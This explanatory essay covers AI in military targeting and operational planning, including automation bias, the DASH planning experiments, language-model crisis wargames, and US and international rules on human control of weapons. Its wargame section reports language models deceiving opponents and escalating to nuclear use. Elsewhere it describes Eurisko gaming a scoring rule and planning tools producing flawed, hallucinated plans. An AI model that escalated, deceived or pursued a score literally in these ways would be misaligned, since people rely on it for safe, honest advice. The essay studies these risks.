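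Holbrook's participants showed some sense of the stakes, even in a simulation. They were less willing to reverse their answer after first identifying civilians than after first identifying enemies. A machine's advice may therefore be less likely to persuade people to attack than to hold fire. This is mildly reassuring, but it may not apply to reviewers who start from a list of suspected enemies.

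The advisers in these experiments were also unrealistically unreliable. They were wrong about half the time or more, while a military would expect its software to be right much more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varies, as in the 1993 monitoring experiment. People checking a good system might therefore miss a larger share of its errors than the laboratory figures suggest, although the system would make fewer errors.

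Real targeting also involves many more people. According to Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, it may take hundreds of people working for months. They can look for new evidence and challenge one another, which a participant alone with a picture cannot do. This gives a planned campaign considerable protection against mistakes, but much less when commanders rush the process, as in the 20-second reviews that an Israeli officer reported for Lavender.

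Neither Holbrook's robot nor the supposed AI in the aircraft experiments was a working AI system. Researchers fixed how often the robot would disagree with a participant, and they randomly assigned right and wrong advice in the aircraft experiments. This let them isolate people's reactions, but a current language model can also give reasons and answer objections. Reviewers might find a wrong target more convincing if a fluent argument comes with it, or they might notice a flaw in the argument that they would have missed with only a label.

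### Remedies

A popular proposal is to have people judge the evidence before they see the machine's advice. Participants in both Holbrook's experiments and the aircraft experiments did this, and Holbrook's still deferred to the machine most of the time. A first judgement evidently does not prevent this when people lack confidence in it and cannot check it. It also leaves a record, so an army could find out how often the advice changes people's minds and whether the changes are improvements.

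Holbrook and colleagues suggest going further, by requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears or by showing it only when someone asks. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. Targeting software poses an extra problem, since the officer is often looking at a building only because the machine proposed it. A headquarters could hide the machine's score and mix its proposals with ordinary buildings, so that analysts had to judge each one themselves. But this would take time, and commanders usually bought the software to save time.

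Explanations don't always help people judge a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues report that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that work best encourage people to check the output for themselves. A message such as "matches 14 of 16 indicators" probably makes a proposal look more authoritative without helping anyone check it. A link to the original photograph, with its date, at least lets the analyst see whether the building has changed.

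The evidence for training is promising but indirect. A fairer test than the West Point comparison would randomly assign half of a group of cadets to receive the training, then give all of them the same mixture of good and bad advice. The training should probably include failures that look plausible, since people who have only seen a machine succeed have no reason to check it. It should also include good advice that seems wrong, or it may teach people to reject more advice of every kind.

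Being told how thoroughly a system had been tested seemed to influence the cadets, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, and relying on the description did not help the cadets. An officer in a smoke-filled city could make a similar mistake by relying on a test result from a clear day over a desert.

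## AI that plans operations from a commander's goal

An officer reviewing a proposed target has one main claim to check, such as whether a building is a command post, while a plan of attack contains dozens of claims about routes, fuel, weather, timing and what the enemy will do next. Militaries call each plan option a course of action. It specifies which forces do what, where and when. Staff officers usually draft several, and a commander picks one. Software that drafts them from a stated goal has a goal-based task almost by definition, but it may produce them by applying rules, using patterns learned from data, or doing something closer to reasoning.

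### From an order to a ranked list

The older planning programs were expert systems. Specialists wrote down facts and rules of doctrine, such as "attack a dug-in enemy only with three times his strength", and a reasoning engine applied them. Hagos and Rawat (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, point out that people can see fairly easily why such a program reached its answer, but that this is much harder with a system trained on data. They also list two projects that went beyond fixed rules before modern language models existed. RAID, described in a 2005 paper, used game theory to estimate what an enemy would do. Deep Green, described in a 2008 paper, ran simulations during an operation so that commanders could adapt their plans.

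*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a design that combines written rules with learned models. Park works at South Korea's defence ministry and Kim at its defence research agency. The paper sets out every step but does not test a working system. Its main example is a battalion that has to secure a hill and a road.

1. A language model reads the order from higher headquarters. It extracts the stated tasks, their purpose, and any further tasks they imply, such as taking the road that leads to an objective.
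2. Software combines high ground, rivers, roads, obstacles and weather into one map. In the example, ridges run across the battalion's path and help the defender, while the road helps the attacker.
3. The system places the enemy on the map. It starts from enemy doctrine, which might put artillery behind hills, then adjusts for the real terrain and adds units that sensors have seen. A generative model estimates where the unseen units are.
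4. The system generates several courses of action and simulates each against the enemy's most likely one.
5. It compares the plans by criteria such as probability of success, damage rates and reliability, then recommends one and explains why.

Large formations appear in the simulation as symbols on a grid, each with an index of combat power. A simulation for a company can show individual weapons.

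Park and colleagues think simple rules are enough for the first look at the terrain. Reading the order requires more judgement because it includes finding implied tasks, which they define as those a commander identifies by his own judgement. In their system, a language model would suggest these tasks. Stored rules are also not enough to estimate where unseen enemy units are, unless the enemy follows his doctrine closely. An enemy commander who puts his headquarters in a valley because it is expected on a hill could mislead the system, which would then score every plan using a map with the headquarters in the wrong place.

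They also consider current AI advanced enough to generate "all possible" courses of action, given good data. That is hard to believe even for an operation by a single battalion. If each of its four companies can take any of five routes at any of six times, each company has 30 choices, and the battalion has 30⁴, or 810,000, combinations before anyone assigns the artillery. A program has to discard most of these without fully simulating them, and the commander never sees the ones it discarded.

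Simulating only the enemy's most likely response can also produce the wrong ranking. If the enemy has a 60 per cent chance of holding the ridge and a 40 per cent chance of counter-attacking, the simulation leaves out the counter-attack.

| Plan | Success if the enemy holds | Success if he counter-attacks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast attack up the road | 80% | 20% | 56% |
| Slower attack with a reserve | 65% | 60% | 63% |

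A simulation that assumes the enemy will hold the ridge ranks the fast attack first, although the slower one has the better overall chance.

### The DASH experiments

Some of the most detailed public figures on such software come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these two-week events, companies and an in-house military team build planning tools, and the organisers compare the results with those of crews working without them. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* describes the three sprints of 2025. The first was about which actions against an object were possible, permissible and desirable, the second about matching weapons to targets, and the third about generating whole courses of action.

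| | Crews without the tools | Software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Accuracy reported as similar |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 48% of the crews' options viable, 97% of the best tool's |

The times for DASH 2 come from Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By those times, the software was 120 times faster for a batch of options and 400 times faster per option. But Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the experiments, said the machines were 16 times faster, according to *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026). The two officers were probably measuring different things, so the only certain conclusion is that the software was much faster.

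The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and the account estimates that one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, a crew would have to weed out about 90 invalid solutions per problem.

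General Claude said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Breaking Defense notes that such subtle errors are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct. If a program has no data on cloud, every plan that relies on the infrared weapon has the same flaw, so ten options may give the commander little more choice than one.

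The figures for DASH 3 come from another Air Force account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Richards and Arrington (2026) explain in *The Machine Staff* that "viable and tactically valid" essentially means that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces. Such a plan can still be a poor choice, or fail against an enemy who reacts unexpectedly.

The comparison also favoured the software. The 97 per cent figure is for the best tool, and Henley gives no figure for the others. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund says this tool's makers had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The crews mostly knew air operations, but had an hour to solve problems that also involved other domains,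 such as space and cyber. The organisers deliberately kept them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

A staff working on familiar problems would probably do better than 48 per cent, but war is likely to bring unfamiliar problems and stress. The test problems were also new to the software. The people and the software were given about 20 pages of briefing documents. People forgot or misremembered parts of them, while the best tools retained everything.

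The weather problem from DASH 2 was not properly retested. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, so people added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools could now choose a suitable weapon for cloudy conditions.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

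The Air Force continued the series in 2026, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speed or viability figures for the latest sprint. It quotes Ohlund as saying that the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would test judgement better than matching weapons to targets does, but they would be harder to score because experts may disagree about which plan was best.

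### Thunderforge and other programmes

It is harder to establish how far headquarters use planning software in their daily work.

| Programme | Intended use | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge | Draft plans, simulate them and compare them | Prototype contract in 2025; reportedly in use at two commands by October 2026 |
| Agent Network | Turn intelligence into options for commanders | Launched in June 2026 |
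| Space Command planning summit | Help prepare a campaign order | Trial in November 2025 |
| Palantir planning chatbot | Suggest responses to enemy activity | Demonstrated |
| Air Force wargame agents | Play both sides in wargames | Planned |

DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded the Thunderforge contract to Scale AI. The first users were to be the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a January 2026 post for Scale AI, Tadross and Jonker still wrote that its agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight, so that capability was apparently unfinished.

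By October, *Media Monitor* (2026), a second-hand news summary, described the technology as deployed at both commands. It also reported that planning teams had completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster in an independent test, with work at least as good as that of control groups. It attributed the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization". The same figure appears in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the company's e-book.

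Even if the figure is right, it is much smaller than the gains in DASH. If it means that teams needed 36 per cent less time, a ten-hour job would still take them 6.4 hours. The gain is probably smaller because people still have to read the software's output, argue about it and agree, and software that drafts options in seconds does little to speed that up.

The Pentagon launched Agent Network with its commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* says the network will start with military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that the Pentagon promises options "within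 seconds" but says the network does not select targets autonomously. These sources describe the launch but do not measure how good the options are.

US Space Command tested AI on a slower kind of planning. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) describes four teams using three AI tools to help develop the command's 2026 campaign order. The command supplied five objectives, and staff checked the software's output.

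Palantir's demonstration shows how a chatbot could link intelligence analysis to planning. In the demonstration, as reported in NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, an analyst asks what an enemy unit might be, and the chatbot suggests an armoured battalion. It then offers an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team, and a commander chooses. If the unit is a convoy of farm machinery, all three options are wrong, and the commander cannot discover the mistake by comparing them.

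The Air Force's wargaming plans are more ambitious. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that the service has asked industry for agents that could represent "every entity" in a game. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that it would use the same planning tools for both sides. He admitted that the Air Force does not really know how to represent the fog of war, and suggested that AI personas of commanders might help.

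### Language models in crisis wargames

Academic wargames have mostly had language models play national leaders. These games show how models act when their instructions do not specify how much violence to use, though they do not test staff planning directly.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in simulated war games. In each game, one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 turns, starting from a calm situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The available actions ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in some form, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less.

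*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models' choices with those of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but could be more aggressive, depending on the model and its instructions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. That is discouraging for Niewood's idea, although newer models may be better at playing a character.

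In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models tried to deceive their opponents and predict their moves. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in nearly every game, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated when it faced a deadline.

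Park and colleagues cite simulations in which models played opposing leaders as evidence that language models can reason strategically. They may be right, but skilful reasoning can still lead a model to a disastrous choice. Payne's games also lacked human players for comparison, and people may use nuclear weapons more readily in a game than in life. The deadline's effect is more directly relevant to planning software because it suggests that one detail of the problem's setup can change how much force a model recommends.

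### Goals, means and scoring rules

In all the planning programmes above, people set the overall aim and the software chooses the steps to achieve it. Those steps often become goals for lower-level units. For example, a battalion ordered to secure a hill may need to take a road, and the company sent to take the road may need to silence a gun. Software that works out these steps is setting goals for the company, even though a person set the battalion's goal.

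A scoring rule also contains goals. Suppose a planning program uses this one:

**score = chance of success (in per cent) − w × expected casualties**

A planning program might score each plan by taking its percentage chance of success and subtracting *w* points for each casualty. If one plan has a 90 per cent chance of success and would result in 30 casualties, and another has an 80 per cent chance and would result in 10, the first scores higher when *w* is 0.2 (84 to 78) and the second scores higher when *w* is 1 (70 to 60). The ranking changes at *w* = 0.5, where avoiding two casualties is worth one percentage point of success. The commander should decide how much risk of failure to accept in order to save lives, but a programmer may have made that decision months earlier by setting *w*. The program could at least show the commander where the ranking changes.

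The rule also compares plans only on the criteria included in the score. Park and colleagues put hospitals and cultural sites on the map, but their example criteria for ranking plans do not include civilian harm. Unless someone adds civilian harm to the score or forbids certain strikes, a plan that endangers a hospital is not penalized for it.

Software can pursue a score very literally. In 1982, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design a fleet for a tabletop space-battle tournament. A new rule made a fleet's agility important, and Eurisko's solution was for the fleet to destroy its own damaged ships, because they slowed down the rest. This was a good way to win the game, but few admirals would accept it in a real operation.

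An incomplete order can do similar damage. Suppose a commander asks for a plan to clear the enemy from a bridge by six in the morning. Heavy bombing might be the quickest way, but it would destroy the bridge. If the purpose was to let other forces cross, the plan would meet the stated goal but ruin the operation. A human subordinate would probably see this without being told. A language model might too, because it can infer the purpose from the order, which is an advantage over older programs that only followed rules. But if the simulation that ranks the plans does not count whether the bridge is still standing, the bombing plan will get the same score even if the model understands the purpose.

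Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, maintain that current systems cannot accurately interpret intent or judge the moral weight of consequences, but they do not test this claim. According to Collins, the tools in DASH 2 ranked their recommendations partly by the commander's intent, though this does not show how well they understood it. A useful test would be to give the software orders with a missing or contradictory purpose and see whether it asks for clarification.

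Machines could also take on more of the goal-setting. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that in a more advanced arrangement the computer would make all the recommendations and do the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing", while people made some final decisions. Prioritizing involves choosing between goals, such as which of ten threats a headquarters should deal with first.

### Cummings's claim against these results

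DASH 3 is evidence against the broadest reading of Cummings's 2017 claim that people are better than machines at judgement under significant uncertainty. The problems were close to knowledge-based for the crews, because they lay outside normal training and had no familiar procedure. Yet the best tool produced viable plans about twice as often as the crews did.

That tool's task was probably different, however. Before the timing began, its makers had already done part of the knowledge-based work by interpreting the documents and turning them into clean data. The remaining task was closer to a search through known forces under known limits. The cloud error in DASH 2 fits her claim better, because the difficulty there was noticing that something relevant was missing. But companies built those tools in two weeks in 2025, so the error does not show what better-prepared software can do now.

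In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) go further than Cummings and argue that language models only imitate judgement, because they work by predicting the next symbol. A plan produced by prediction may still work, so this argument does not settle whether a particular plan is good. More practically, they worry that leaders who mistake the imitation for real deliberation will defer to it.

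Somebody therefore has to know enough about infrared weapons to ask about the cloud. Richards and Arrington want to use AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while largely keeping the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it. They also warn against cutting too much expertise. The two parts may be hard to separate. Officers learn to recognise a bad plan partly by drafting plans themselves, so Bainbridge's warning about lost practice applies to them too.

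## Rules on which decisions must stay with people

In all the systems described so far, a person still approves a target, watches a screen or questions a plan. Rules on military AI mostly rely on that person as a safeguard, although operators tire, lose practice and defer to machines. How well the safeguard works therefore depends heavily on what the rules require the person to do, and when.

### The US directive

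The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A department summary adds that people who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war, and that each weapon must have performed reliably under realistic conditions.

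The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. The directive permits both semi-autonomous weapons, which attack a target or specific group of targets that a person has selected, and autonomous weapons, which select their own targets.

CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) notes that the 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 did not require a person to approve each attack or be able to stop it, though some readers assume the directive does. The 2012 version set broad policy and a process for senior officials to approve or reject new uses of autonomy. The 2023 version keeps that process and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

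The judgement can therefore come long before the attack. CAPTOR, a US naval mine of 1979, was anchored in deep water, detected submarines by sound and released a torpedo at a hostile one. Nobody had to approve the shot, but the people who laid the mine could reasonably judge that it would hit no civilians, because it did not attack surface ships. The crews of friendly submarines would know where the minefields were.

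On land, such a judgement goes out of date faster. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter a search area at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives is about 8 per cent in the first ten minutes, but 63 per cent over two hours. According to CNAS, Pentagon leaders never fielded LOCAAS, a munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, even though it passed its tests. They thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially in longer or wider searches.

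The directive does not require anyone to be watching, so it does not assume an unusually attentive operator. Its weakness is that a design can allow judgement that nobody exercises. For example, the Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, and the design allowed them to use it.

### Attempts to revise it

In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline fell in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

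In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS argues for a larger change, in which software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike would count as a weapon system in its own right. That might bring systems such as Maven under the directive's review, even though an officer formally approves each strike.

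Military doctrine may be moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The guidance refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a person initiates them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The two statements are compatible if the guidance describes the future and the official was describing the present. However, the vigilance research gives more reason to worry about monitoring than about any other human job.

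The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to make the phrase about human judgment more specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft law, which the committee finished in June, that would require:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or stop the weapon;
- fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control;
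- enough data for the operator to monitor the system;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Most of these provisions give supervisors better tools. But supervision tends to fail when one person oversees too many weapons, works too long a shift or has too little time to decide, and none of the provisions sets limits on these. The records may be more useful, because they would let the military find out how often its operators catch mistakes. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check the weapons, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

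### The talks in Geneva

International rules are less settled. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2019 they agreed that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use force. That agreement does not specify what anyone must do before an attack, since a commander can be responsible for a strike without having reviewed it.

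In September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a report intended to prepare the next step. According to Glavcom's summary of a Washington Post account, based on three people familiar with the closed meetings, US and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on the last day getting provisions removed. One would have required a person to verify military targets identified by AI before a strike. Others would have required systems to work "predictably" and "reliably", and another dealt with ethical considerations.

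UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* overstates what happened, because the talks were advisory and no such rules were in force. The US government requires at home some of what it removed in Geneva, since NSPM-11 calls for national-security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This suggests that the US delegates objected partly to making this an international obligation, not to reliability itself.

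The verification provision dealt most directly with human control, but its value would have depended on what counted as verifying. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was a man could have claimed to meet it.

The CCW's five-day review conference followed in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 states supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

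*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened. Løvold favours a treaty, but the change is clear from the successive drafts.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to codify existing law |
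| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. The final mandate gives experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. It does not settle whether the instrument will require human control, or what such control would mean.

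Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a ban would cover drones like the ten that a Ukrainian unit reportedly sent towards Bakhmut, but probably not a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. It would also depend less on an operator's attention than a rule about verifying targets would, because it limits what the weapon may attack.

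### Keeping a person in control of each attack

Many supporters of a treaty want "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Cummings objects that the phrase could describe very different jobs. It could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or that a person monitors it until impact and can abort the attack. She doubts that either amounts to much control. Someone monitoring an attack has to absorb a lot of information quickly, and people under time pressure tend to overlook relevant evidence.

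In one of her examples, people had full control. In April 1994, US fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on a US radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but a colleague on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, did not know this. One investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

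The case shows that having a person make the final decision does not guarantee a good one. It is weaker evidence for replacing the pilots with a machine, because a machine could also have misidentified the helicopters without the message the pilots lacked.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his own mistake as a soldier to argue for human judgement on the spot. In 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that AI which combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have helped, but he thinks it would be wrong to let the machine decide.

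He argues that ground combat depends on inferring what people intend. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to tell which. In his view, software compares its inputs with statistical patterns, and more data will not turn this comparison into judgement.

Ramos had several apparently consistent reports and was still wrong, so his mistake does not support the claim that people judge such scenes well. But he told his commander at once that the decision had been his, and there was no doubt about whom to question, which supports a claim about responsibility.

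*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) defends human decisions on related grounds. It responds to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who thinks critics of autonomous weapons idealise human judgement. It argues that the laws of war were written for people, with human abilities and limits in mind, so critics can reasonably doubt that machines fit them without believing that people are especially good. An investigator can ask a commander what he knew and why he thought an attack was proportionate, but cannot learn either from a program's match score for an image.

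This is a good reason to keep a person responsible, but it does not show that the person must act in the last few seconds. A commander who had an hour to study the area before launch might give a better answer than an operator who had eight seconds to press "abort".

### Testing and approving the weapon beforehand

Cummings instead proposes "meaningful human certification", which would involve two kinds of approval. A senior decision maker would certify that a target is legitimate and specify under what conditions. The military and the manufacturer would have to show that the weapon can identify and engage such targets better than people could in similar circumstances, including when the situation changes.

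She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets. But a certified weapon can still hit the wrong building if people choose the wrong target. In 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. Better homing would not have prevented this, because faulty maps and a poor review had produced the wrong coordinates. However, the planners had time to check the target, which a pilot flying over it seldom has.

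This approach suits people's limits better because they can do the difficult work before the attack, when they are rested and can consult colleagues. It also benefits from machines not getting tired or frightened. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, contrast AI, which is immune to physical and emotional strain, with drone pilots, who suffer fatigue, distress and overload. They also worry that delegating these decisions would leave nobody properly accountable. Cummings would address this by holding manufacturers as well as the military accountable, partly by ending US weapons makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

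CNAS supports the case for machines with an analysis of US operations in Afghanistan, in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. People made most of the misidentifications, but they also made most of the identifications, so the analysis shows room for improvement without showing that machines would do better. Freedom from fatigue is an advantage only if the machine identifies targets correctly. Software that mistakes one type of ambulance for a military truck may repeat the error in every copy of the weapon, at any hour.

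Certification therefore depends on testing, and Cummings admitted in 2019 that engineers did not know how to test such systems adequately. They could not predict when image-recognition software would fail, for example on a vehicle lying on its side. Software has improved since then, but even a weapon that makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials could plausibly have an error rate as high as 1 per cent. The trials also provide little evidence about situations that nobody thought to include.

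The choice of conditions can reverse a test's result. Suppose a test includes nine targets in open country for every one in a town.

| | Error rate in open country | Error rate in towns | Error rate in the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 2% | 20% | 3.8% |
| People | 5% | 8% | 5.3% |

The weapon passes its test as better than people, but an army that then used it in a city would make two and a half times as many mistakes as it would with people. A certificate would have to specify where the weapon may be used, and somebody would have to notice when the war had moved outside those limits. Noticing this is a knowledge-based task, although a headquarters often has more time for it than an operator does during an attack.

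Institutions can also be inattentive. Certification moves the burden from a tired operator to an organisation that may be short of staff and in a hurry. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

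Cummings and Ramos agree more about present weapons than their proposals suggest. Both accept autonomy where there is little uncertainty. Cummings gives the example of mapped buildings, and Ramos mentions the open ocean and high altitude. When they wrote, neither would have trusted a machine to choose targets in a chaotic street. They differ about the future. Ramos thinks the obstacle is built into AI, whereas Cummings thinks militaries would be obliged to use machines that were shown to do better than people.

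For now, having a person decide at the moment of attack is most justified when that person can notice something the weapon cannot detect, as when a pilot sees soldiers surrendering. Ukraine's rule on human confirmation makes sense for this reason. If the operator sees only the machine's label for the target and has a few seconds to respond, testing the weapon and restricting where it may search will probably prevent more mistakes than adding another approval step.

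### Limits set by AI developers

Some AI suppliers have tried to set their own limits. In 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, asked for contractual assurances that the US military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story, Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth also moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging national security systems, and Anthropic sued.

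NSPM-11 then made the Pentagon's position general policy. Mondaq reports that it directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that it also requires that no company be able, without prior approval, to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that US forces depend on.

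The government's concern is reasonable because a supplier that could switch off software during a battle might endanger soldiers. Elected officials, who answer to voters and courts, should arguably decide how the military fights. But a promise to stay within the law would not have met Anthropic's request, because Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons if they pass review. A developer may also know more than its customer about how its model fails, and can act on that knowledge by refusing a use.

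The assurances the company sought but did not get would have covered only part of the problem. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not apply to Claude's work in Maven, because an officer looks at each proposed target, however briefly. The memorandum also directs agencies to use AI from many suppliers, so one company's refusal may affect which model the military uses more than what it uses the model for.
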